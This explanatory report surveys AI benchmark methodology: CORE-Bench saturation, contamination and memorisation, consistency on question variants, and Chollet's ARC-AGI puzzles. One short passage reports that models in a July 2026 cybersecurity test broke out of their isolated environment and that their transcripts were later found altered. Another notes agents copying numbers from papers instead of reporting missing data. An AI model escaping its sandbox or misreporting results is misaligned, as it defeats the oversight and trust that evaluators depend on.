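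Agents with equal scores can also have different abilities. Opus 4.5 failed seven of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and seven with OpenCode, but it failed only one task with both. Someone who picked the right tool for each task would have solved 38 tasks, compared with 32 using either tool alone.

Even updating a scaffold can change an agent's score. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, in which it gave up sooner and ran fewer commands. Anyone publishing a score should therefore name the scaffold version as well as the model.

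### Does the skill carry over to other fields?

Developers who fix an agent's mistakes on a benchmark can unintentionally tailor it to that benchmark's quirks. To check for this, Nadgir and colleagues put together 19 more tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Different fields organise their code differently and use different software.

Twelve versions of Codex CLI, which differed in model, reasoning effort and number of helper agents, scored between 84% and 100%. On average, they scored about 91% on the new tasks and 94% on CORE-Bench v1.1. With only 19 tasks, one failure lowers a score by more than five points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

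The result makes it unlikely that the agents had learned only the original papers or fields. But it is a modest test of transfer, because the same team wrote most of the new tasks at the same time as the old ones and with the same structure. As before, the agents had to run working code and report specific results.

The team's cleanup of the tasks may also have raised the scores slightly. The team first checked both passes and failures, but in the final round it checked only failures, and removed five tasks as a result. It was therefore more likely to catch errors that lowered agents' scores than errors that raised them. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, because its filter favoured questions that models answered differently from the answer key.

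### Should researchers retire a benchmark that agents have solved?

Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, as when MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU. Nadgir and colleagues argue that this wastes useful information. The best agents on CORE-Bench v1.1 now have similar accuracy but still differ in cost and reliability.

The claim that the benchmark is saturated is based on the cautious method of Akhtar and colleagues, which treats 39 tasks as if there were only about six. By that method, the fifth-best agent would have to score below about 62% to count as clearly worse than a perfect one. The claim also holds with the ordinary standard error, since the threshold would then be about 91% and the fifth-best agent scored 97.4%.

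OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both reached 97.4% with Codex CLI, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less at the settings tested. Cost comparisons are more meaningful on a solved benchmark, because if one agent solves 40% of the tasks and another 60%, the cheaper one may just have stopped sooner.

To test reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran each of five agents five more times and asked it after every task how confident it was. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, models were far too confident in their wrong answers.

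The agents' low confidence did not help identify wrong answers, because none of the agents did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number had no relation to whether the final answer was right. Installing old scientific software nearly always produces errors, and a capable agent gets past them. A user who rechecked every answer with a confidence below 50% would spend most of the time on correct ones.

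This is a good reason to keep using CORE-Bench, but researchers still need harder benchmarks. They can measure cost and confidence on those too, and when agents pass 38 of 39 tasks, there are very few failures left to learn from.

### How much time does an agent save?

A high score doesn't show that an agent is useful to a person, because checking its work may take longer than doing the job alone. Nadgir and colleagues tested this in a small randomised study. Five of them each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI for five papers and no AI, not even in search results, for the other five. The study covered 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from social science. Two or three people worked on each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without.

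Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster. To allow for both, the team used the model

ln(time) = α + β × manual + paper effect + person effect + error

where "manual" is 1 for sessions without the agent and 0 for sessions with it. The estimate of β was 0.7485, and e^0.7485 is 2.11, so manual sessions took 2.11 times as long. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

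The true effect in these sessions was probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 with the agent did. The study also measured how long each session lasted, not how hard the person worked. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help once started, so the person could have been doing something else.

People worked faster with the agent without getting worse results. They matched the published number in 18 of 25 sessions with it and 15 of 25 without it. Both rates are well below the agents' scores on CORE-Bench, partly because nobody had selected these papers for being fully reproducible. A mismatch could come from an error by the agent or the person, or from a problem in the paper.

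Human input still mattered in some sessions. One agent worked out that training all 40 of a paper's models would take more than ten days, so it stopped to ask the researcher, who agreed to use versions the paper's authors had already trained. Another agent wasted over half an hour because it hadn't followed the README's advice about which version of R to install.

The study is too small to show how much time other scientists would save. All five participants had co-written the paper, knew when they were using the agent, and had experience with this kind of work. The machine learning papers had all won awards and may have had better code than most. The researchers also chose only papers whose code they expected to run in under 45 minutes.

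### Papers with messier code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) criticises CORE-Bench for selecting projects that were already reproducible. The projects come from CodeOcean, which requires a working software environment, while most researchers just upload their files elsewhere. Alizadeh and colleagues collected 54 papers from five online repositories and wrote 221 questions about them. The papers' code was often missing libraries or used file paths that worked only on the author's computer.

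Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly. Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. CORE-Bench counts a paper as solved only if every answer is right, and by that rule Claude Code solved 78.0% of the papers and Codex solved 35.8%. Codex with the same model had solved 97.4% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1.

Messier code explains only part of this gap. Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web search, which the CORE-Bench agents could use, and asked roughly four questions per paper, twice as many as in CORE-Bench. The prompt also made a large difference, since Codex had answered only 47.2% of the questions before they gave it extra advice on fixing broken code. Still, the results support their criticism by showing that an agent can do almost perfectly on tidy packages yet fail on many ordinary ones.

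Their own benchmark partly has the same problem. They ran each paper's code three times and kept only the results that matched the published findings every time, so apart from ten questions for which the data was missing, it also consists of results they had already reproduced.

They also tested both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, and both got every answer right. When the team removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, Claude Code fully solved 81% of the papers and Codex 69%. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents had been using the names to find or recall answers. But about two thirds of Codex's decline came from papers where it couldn't run the code or produce an answer. It may previously have relied on what it knew about those papers, or removing the names may have broken some of the code.

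Two other benchmarks test parts of the job that CORE-Bench makes easy. *ClaroAI-Bench* uses 35 biomedical papers and also scores whether the data and code are available and whether the agent can rebuild the software environment. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, from 2026, uses 16 psychology papers that had passed their journal's own reproducibility check. With the authors' code, GPT-5.5 reproduced 73% of the results and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 70%. When they had to write the analysis themselves, each reproduced only about 40%.

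Grading was a problem there too. Under a stricter rule, GPT-5.5's score fell from 73% to 57% while Claude's barely changed, which reversed their ranking. For more than half of the values, the stricter rule required more precision than the paper gave.

Ten questions in Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark have missing data and test whether an agent will report that, which CORE-Bench does not test. Without the published paper, Claude Code and Codex both reported the missing data every time. When they also had the paper to read, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they sometimes copied the number from the paper. In a benchmark made only of reproducible papers, an agent that copied the published number would usually be marked correct.

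## Do high scores come from memory?

High scores come partly from memory. Leading models can recite items from some well-known benchmarks, and training on similar material can raise a model's score even on questions it has never seen. But finding a leaked item doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, and models also fail altered questions for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Four ways to learn a fixed test

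A model's training data may contain exact copies of the test items, paraphrases of them, or closely similar items, including synthetic ones that a developer generated for practice. If the model has tools, it can also look up the answers during the test.

| Route | How testers look for it | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Search the training data for matching text, or prompt the model to recite the item | Most developers keep their data private, and a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it |
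| Paraphrases | Search for texts with the same meaning | Ordinary text matching misses them, and a search by meaning also needs the data |
| Similar items | Compare scores on the benchmark with scores on related ones | Two benchmarks may differ in difficulty or in the skills they need |
| Answers found online | Read the log of pages visited, or rerun the test without web access | Many commercial systems don't reveal the full log |

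*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior knowledge as contamination only if it lets a model score without the ability that the test claims to measure. A model that remembers a paper on hummingbird anatomy has the kind of knowledge that Humanity's Last Exam tests, but one that remembers the exam's answer key could answer a question on the subject without knowing any anatomy.

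Keeping questions private keeps copies and paraphrases of them out of training data, but a developer can still train on similar items. A model may also have been trained on the published case reports used to write a private medical question. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five types of contamination. They had outside coders examine 41 reports and evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about details, so the audit's finer results are less reliable.

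### Copies in the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that, under a cautious definition, 13.8% of MMLU's questions were contaminated, rising to 66.7% in the worst subject. In a separate experiment with six leading models, 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation. The gap between 13.8% and 72.5% shows how much the result depends on the method. Neither figure measures how much contamination raised scores, since a model might have answered a leaked question correctly without having seen it.

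SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 real software problems, provides more direct evidence. Each problem comes from a public code repository that also contains the programmers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 received each problem and its fix, then had up to 15 turns to draw out any memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. For the strongest cases, a further model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't included too much of the answer. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone.

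Reciting a fix proves that the model has seen it, but not that seeing it changed the score. Better evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote from memory in its reasoning that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. If all 31 successes came from memory, memory would account for about six points of its score, or more if it also helped with other tasks.

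OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But it later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Training on similar items

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for long stretches of identical text. This misses training text that poses the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for these "semantic duplicates" in the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They converted 1% of its initial training text and all of its later training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged whether the closest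 matches posed the same problem as a test item, or a more general version of it.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters, including the published methods for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together caught only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones. The search also found exact copies of about half the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

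The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain one. A model that learns to flatten lists from such examples has learned something useful. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark generates new problems for every test, counts learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning. So it matters whether the gains extend beyond one benchmark.

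Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark's items and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. Training on texts only similar to the items made almost no difference. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same, which is why the researchers call the gains "shallow generalization". They estimate that duplicates naturally make up about 4 in 10,000 training items. Even at that rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

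This is strong evidence that similar items can inflate a score, because the researchers controlled what the model trained on. The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they paired with MuSR, so that test could easily have missed a real improvement in reasoning. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so they used synthetic ones. The 10-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much duplicates had inflated Olmo's published score.

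The MuSR result also shows a weakness in the common check of comparing a model's scores on public and private questions. If training on half of a benchmark helps equally with the other half, training on the public questions will make the private ones easier too. A model could then score the same on both even though both scores were inflated.

### Looking up the answers

In an early study of looked-up answers, Han and colleagues checked whether agents had retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many datasets. This check misses answers found on forums and exam-preparation sites, and an agent that opened a dataset's page may not have found the answer there.

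In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more extensive checks on Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that shows every search and page visit. They looked for a wider range of suspicious sites, measured how much of a question's wording appeared on each page, and had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer. On one benchmark where people had also labelled the leaks, the judging model found 83% of them with no false alarms.

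Leakage varied widely between benchmarks. For about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page containing the answer, and it got about 95% of those questions right. It found answers to only three of 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Its score on those 149 rose from 15.4% without web search to 24.8% with it, so the three leaked answers account for at most two points of the nine-point gain.

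Wang and colleagues give a higher figure for the exam, up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score and its 20.8% on questions where its searches turned up no suspicious site. But that comparison assumes the questions with and without suspicious sites were equally hard. On two of the other five benchmarks, the agent did worse when suspicious sites came up, perhaps because it searched longest on the hardest questions.

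Finding an answer online may also change a score very little. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, an American medical exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. It may have learned enough medicine in training to answer the questions, or it may have memorised the answers, and the score without web search doesn't show which.

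Logs aren't always reliable either. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment. An independent investigation found that the transcripts had changed. Accounts differ on whether the breach itself gave the models any answers, and the test ran with deliberately relaxed safeguards, so this one case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

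### New questions for old tests

If a model has memorised a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 word problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, an older set of grade-school problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it.

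In the same year, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores usually fell when the numbers changed. They fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant clause, for example that some of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average. But adding a clause also changes the task. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model could wrongly treat every detail as relevant even if it hadn't memorised any of the problems.

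Two comparisons from 2026 found little sign of memorised answers. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private questions, 47 model configurations got almost the same results on both sets, with a correlation of about 0.97, and none did noticeably better on the public questions. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares models' results on Vietnam's 2025 exams, which had been online for over a year, with their results on the new 2026 exams, using students' marks to adjust for changes in difficulty. Across ten subjects, the models showed no statistically clear drop on the new exams, though the comparison could have missed small effects.

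*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, checked this kind of test by deliberately contaminating two systems. One was given the public cases and their recommended answers in its prompt, and the other was trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Comparing scores on public and private questions can therefore reveal that a model has memorised answers, even if the comparison misses the broader gains that Olmo 3 made on MuSR.

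Humanity's Last Exam has a set of private questions for checking whether models have memorised the public ones. But Scale AI's page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives no model's score on them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in public scores comes from exposure to the questions. In September 2026, the organisers used some of the harder private questions to replace easy ones in HLE-Rolling, the updated version of the exam. If the remaining private questions are easier on average as a result, any future comparison of public and private scores would have to allow for that.

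### Humanity's First Exam

Models can also be inconsistent on questions too new to have leaked. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They distinguish a model's ceiling, which is what it can do at least once in several attempts, from its floor, which is what it does every time.

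The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but test the same skill. The researchers collected six replies to every question. If *c* of the six are right, the chance that four replies drawn at random from the six are all right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The family's floor score is the product of these chances for its four questions. The ceiling score is the chance that at least one of the 16 drawn replies, four per question, is right.

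Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It is right 23 times out of 24, or 96% of the time. But the fourth question contributes a factor of only 5/15, so the family's floor score is 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on the same question | Right on all 16 replies in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
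| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average floor score was 86%. All five had ceiling scores of 100%.

Much of this drop is arithmetic. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, its floor score would be 0.938⁴, or about 77%, slightly below the actual 80.5%. Kelly and colleagues go too far in concluding that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. They reason that failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. But one right reply out of 16 is enough for a perfect ceiling score, and across all the models, about half of the lost floor score came from questions that a model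 got wrong all six times.

It is also unclear whether people would do better on the same measure, because nobody tested them on the variants. Four people tried each original question without calculators or copy and paste, and their answers were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. The researchers had already dropped originals that fewer than three of the four people solved. At 90.8% per question, a person whose mistakes were unrelated would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

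The questions aren't typical requests, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were written.

The results suggest that the best models have largely overcome the kind of weakness GSM-Symbolic exposed in 2024, at least on elementary tasks. On the 40 families that involve mathematics or following simple rules, GPT-6.2 Astra had a floor score of 98.3% and Gemini 4 Neon had 97.5%. Only three of those families are plain arithmetic, so this is not a direct repeat of the older test.

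### Other reasons for failing a variant

A lower score on an altered question doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original, because the new version may be harder or badly written. Kelly and colleagues checked 251 families and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. A less careful study might have counted many of these as failures of reasoning. Testing people on both versions, as the Vietnamese exams did, shows whether the new questions are harder.

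Some failures come from misreading an image. In Humanity's First Exam, a language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model gave almost the same figure. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its floor score by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision, which suggests that longer reasoning does little to correct a misread image. A tester could replace the image with an accurate description to see whether the model then answers correctly.

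Asking a model the same question several times reveals occasional lapses. In some wrong replies, mostly from smaller models, the model worked out the right result but wrote a different final answer. Refusals also count as failures and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's floor score by 4.4 points.

A model can also fail a puzzle because the answer is too long for it to write out. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 12 tokens to write each move, so eight disks would take about 3,000 tokens and 15 would take about 393,000. A model with an output limit of 128,000 tokens would fail the larger puzzle even if its method were correct. Srivastava and colleagues cite a reply to earlier claims that models had failed at reasoning. The reply attributes many of those failures to limits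 like this and to ambiguous instructions.

A model that has memorised the answer to a published question should score higher on it than on several new variants. In Humanity's First Exam, the originals were as new as the variants. The leading 12 models' scores for answering the same question correctly four times differed by at most 4.5 points between the two. A much larger gap on an old public test would be good evidence of memorisation if people had found both versions equally hard. Memory can also lower a score. In 8% of the wrong replies, the model overlooked a detail that the question's author had changed, and gave the answer to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise.

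To measure how many points memory adds, researchers need two copies of a model that differ only in whether they trained on the test material, as in the experiments with Olmo 3. When a model's training data is secret, only its developers can run that experiment from the start.

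## Why is it argued that a fixed test cannot show adaptation?

A high score on a fixed test may be poor evidence that a model can learn something new, even if the model has memorised nothing. The best-known argument for this comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. It is a strong argument against treating test scores as a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out every fixed test. In the same paper, Chollet presented a fixed test of his own, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns.

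### How to buy a score

Chollet reasons roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark score shows how skilled a system is at a particular task.
2. Developers can give a system that skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training it on a vast number of examples. With enough of either, Chollet writes, they can "buy" any level of skill.
3. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ enormously in how much help they needed to reach it.
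4. So the score alone does not show how efficiently a system would learn a task that nobody had prepared it for.

Suppose two programs convert dates from one calendar to another. One uses a conversion rule written by its programmers, and the other uses a stored table of the roughly 365,000 dates in the next thousand years. Both score 100% on any test of dates in that period, but neither can handle a third calendar. A person who had worked out the conversion from five examples might get the same score, and could probably work out the third calendar too.

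An exam can be informative about people and much less so about models. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out that a good result on the bar exam is a reasonable sign that a student will make a competent lawyer. Examiners know roughly how much time and material a law student has had to learn from, but for most language models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the training resembled the exam.

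### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet wants to measure the learning rather than the skill that comes out of it. He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In outline, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

All three quantities depend on the shortest program that would solve the task. *P*, for priors, is the share of that solution already in the system before training. *E*, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, on the same scale. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal, even to an ideal learner. The full formula also accounts for the value of each task, the skill level the system has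 to reach, and the different courses of training that could get it there.

Suppose one system starts with a tenth of the solution (*P* = 0.1), learns a little from a few examples (*E* = 0.15) and has to work out half the solution for itself (*GD* = 0.5). It gets 0.5/(0.1 + 0.15), or 2. Another starts with the same tenth but has practised nearly every variation of the task, so *E* is 0.9 and *GD* is 0.1. It gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1. By Chollet's measure the first system is 20 times as intelligent as the second, though the two could have identical exam scores.

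Nobody can calculate these numbers for a language model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Some people also reject the definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that benchmarks based on the definition may measure only aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Both objections are reasonable, but neither affects the four steps above, because someone can think that intelligence is much more than efficient learning and still agree that a score doesn't show how a system got its skill.

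### Three claims in one

The statement that fixed tests can't show adaptation usually combines three claims, each of which has a different remedy.

The simplest is that the model may already know the items. New or private questions take care of that.

A model may also know the type of task already, even if every item is new. Someone who has solved a thousand sudoku puzzles isn't learning a new game when they solve another, so a tester who wants to see whether they can learn one would need to use a different game.

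Finally, a test that gives no feedback may leave the model nothing to adapt to, because the model can't try an answer, see it fail and change its approach. The remedy is some form of interaction.

| Claim | Humanity's Last Exam | CORE-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items may be known | Applies to the public questions | Applies: the papers and their code were already public | Mostly doesn't apply: visitors write new prompts, though some repeat old ones |
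| The type of task may be known | Applies: developers can train on other short academic questions | Applies: installing and running code is everyday programming work | Applies: developers can train on past prompts and votes |
| There is no feedback | Applies: one question, one reply | Doesn't apply: the agent sees every error message | Applies to most battles: few visitors write back, and the vote comes after the replies |

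CORE-Bench agents get plenty of feedback, but they don't have to learn new rules from it, because their training already covered how software libraries and error messages work.

### What other critics propose

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) are mainly concerned with questions that models may have already seen. They note that scores on MMLU and GSM8K drop sharply when someone reorders the options, rewords the question or adds a distraction. They consider this unavoidable when questions are fixed and models train on most of the web, and they want programs to generate new questions at test time.

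That would stop answers from leaking, but it could make the second problem worse. A program that can generate unlimited test questions can also generate unlimited practice questions. In his advice on designing benchmarks, Chollet warned against tasks for which developers can produce new data at will, because they could then achieve a high score through practice.

Designers of game-based tests put more weight on interaction. In *GameArena*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that static datasets leak and saturate, while Chatbot Arena does not separate reasoning from style and lets visitors choose the prompts. In one of their games, a person thinks of an object and the model has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it. Each answer should change what the model asks next. But the game is old and has simple rules, so the model has to identify the object without having to discover how to play.

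*EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same criticisms of static tests and the Arena, but classifies GameArena itself as not dynamic because the model's moves don't change its surroundings. In EvoEmpirBench's maze game, the agent sees only the area around it and can break through walls if it finds a pickaxe.

They also tested learning more directly by letting some agents keep notes on what had worked in earlier games. With notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 64% of the mazes, up from 46%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved only from 69% to 72%, a difference of three mazes out of 90. People finished 90% of the mazes. These models are now well out of date, but comparing the same agent before and after experience comes much closer to what Chollet wanted than a single score does.

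### A fixed test of learning

Chollet's own puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several closed outlines, and the second might be the same except that the largest outline is filled in yellow. A person would probably see the rule after two or three examples. Guessing won't work, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours.

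The puzzles are designed to fit the formula. They rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects hold together or that a shape has an inside and an outside, to keep prior knowledge equal. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, to keep experience low, and uses a new rule, to keep generalisation difficulty high.

ARC-AGI-1 is static in most senses, since its puzzles and answers are fixed and the solver gets almost no feedback. It still requires adaptation, because the solver has to learn an unfamiliar rule from examples during the test and act on it. This conflicts with the third claim, which implies that such a test gives the solver nothing to adapt to. A test like this does leave out exploration, because the solver never has to decide what to try in order to find out more.

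Chollet recognised this limit in 2019. He suggested a version in which the solver could request new grids, propose answers and be told whether they were right. The solver's score would depend on how much feedback it needed to solve the puzzle reliably.

However, worked examples test learning only when the model doesn't already know the rule they demonstrate. The solved questions before each MMLU item in GPT-3's prompt mostly demonstrated the format, since five multiple-choice questions can't teach much about a subject like American history.

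A fixed question can also require new reasoning without any examples. The black hole problems that Anthropic's models solved show that fixed wording alone doesn't make a question a test of memory, although these problems could not have been benchmark items at the time.

### What ARC-AGI-1 registered in 2024

For five years, bigger models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although scores on ordinary exams had risen sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before it answered.

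Chollet, who had long argued that larger models alone would not be enough, called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He thinks of earlier language models as huge stores of small programs. A prompt retrieves one, and the model fails if none is suitable. In his view, o3 could combine pieces of what it had learned into a new program for each puzzle, though he admitted that he was speculating about how it worked.

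Running o3 cost about $27 a puzzle for its lower score and $4,560 for its higher one, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence doesn't count the cost of computing, so by that definition the expense wouldn't make o3 less intelligent.

There are better reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and at the time ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. People had also found ways to solve some of the puzzles with very little learning. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The program's skill came from the prior knowledge of the people who wrote those operations. Chollet says brute-force methods like this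 could reach as much as 50%.

Still, the contrast with GPT-4o is hard to explain by exposure to the puzzles alone. GPT-4o had probably seen the public puzzles too, because they had been online since 2019, but it failed nearly all the private ones. A fixed test with private items therefore detected a real change in what models could do, which a saturated exam like MMLU had little room to show.

The most convincing evidence that a fixed puzzle can test learning comes from a much weaker system. ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, which starts each puzzle with a small, randomly initialised network and trains it on that puzzle alone, without any text or other puzzles. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The designers chose the network's structure, which counts as prior knowledge by Chollet's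 definition, but all its information about a puzzle's particular rule must come from that puzzle's examples.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps, or symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People need about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 37.6% of the puzzles, and software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers had solved 54%.

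The official ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists people at 100%. The organisers used more than 400 untrained participants to make sure that people could solve every puzzle, but this doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the organisers' technical paper implies a human score of about 53%, and that AI has already passed it.

### Practising for private puzzles

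Models cannot memorise puzzles that stay private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of exposure even for private puzzles, because 120 of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have passed through the servers of companies whose models took the test.

A more serious problem is that a developer can train a model on the same type of puzzle without seeing any of the private ones. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the process. This could produce millions of practice puzzles. A private puzzle would then probably resemble one the model had already solved, so the model would have little left to learn during the test.

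How well this works depends on how many rules there are to cover. If each rule combines two different operations from a set of 200, and their order matters, there are 39,800 possible rules. A million practice puzzles would cover each one about 25 times. With three operations there are almost 7.9 million rules, and a million puzzles could cover at most 13% of them. Longer rules therefore offer some protection, but only until developers generate more puzzles or the model learns to combine familiar operations, a skill that is at least part of what the test was supposed to measure.

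The Foundation believes that practice of this kind has inflated scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The Foundation's prompt didn't mention ARC or say which digit meant which colour, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colours for those digits. Random guessing from a list of the ten colours would match both correctly only one time in 90.

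This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate practice, since a model could pick up the colour code from the public puzzles or from other people's programs for solving them. In its 2025 analysis, ARC Prize said it couldn't tell whether the overfitting was intentional and didn't know how much it had helped. A model that recognises an ARC puzzle may still have to work out the rule.

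Outsiders can't retrain Gemini 3 without ARC-like puzzles and compare the scores, but they could present the same puzzles with unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits. A large drop in score would suggest that the model had relied on the usual format, although the new symbols might also make the grids harder to read.

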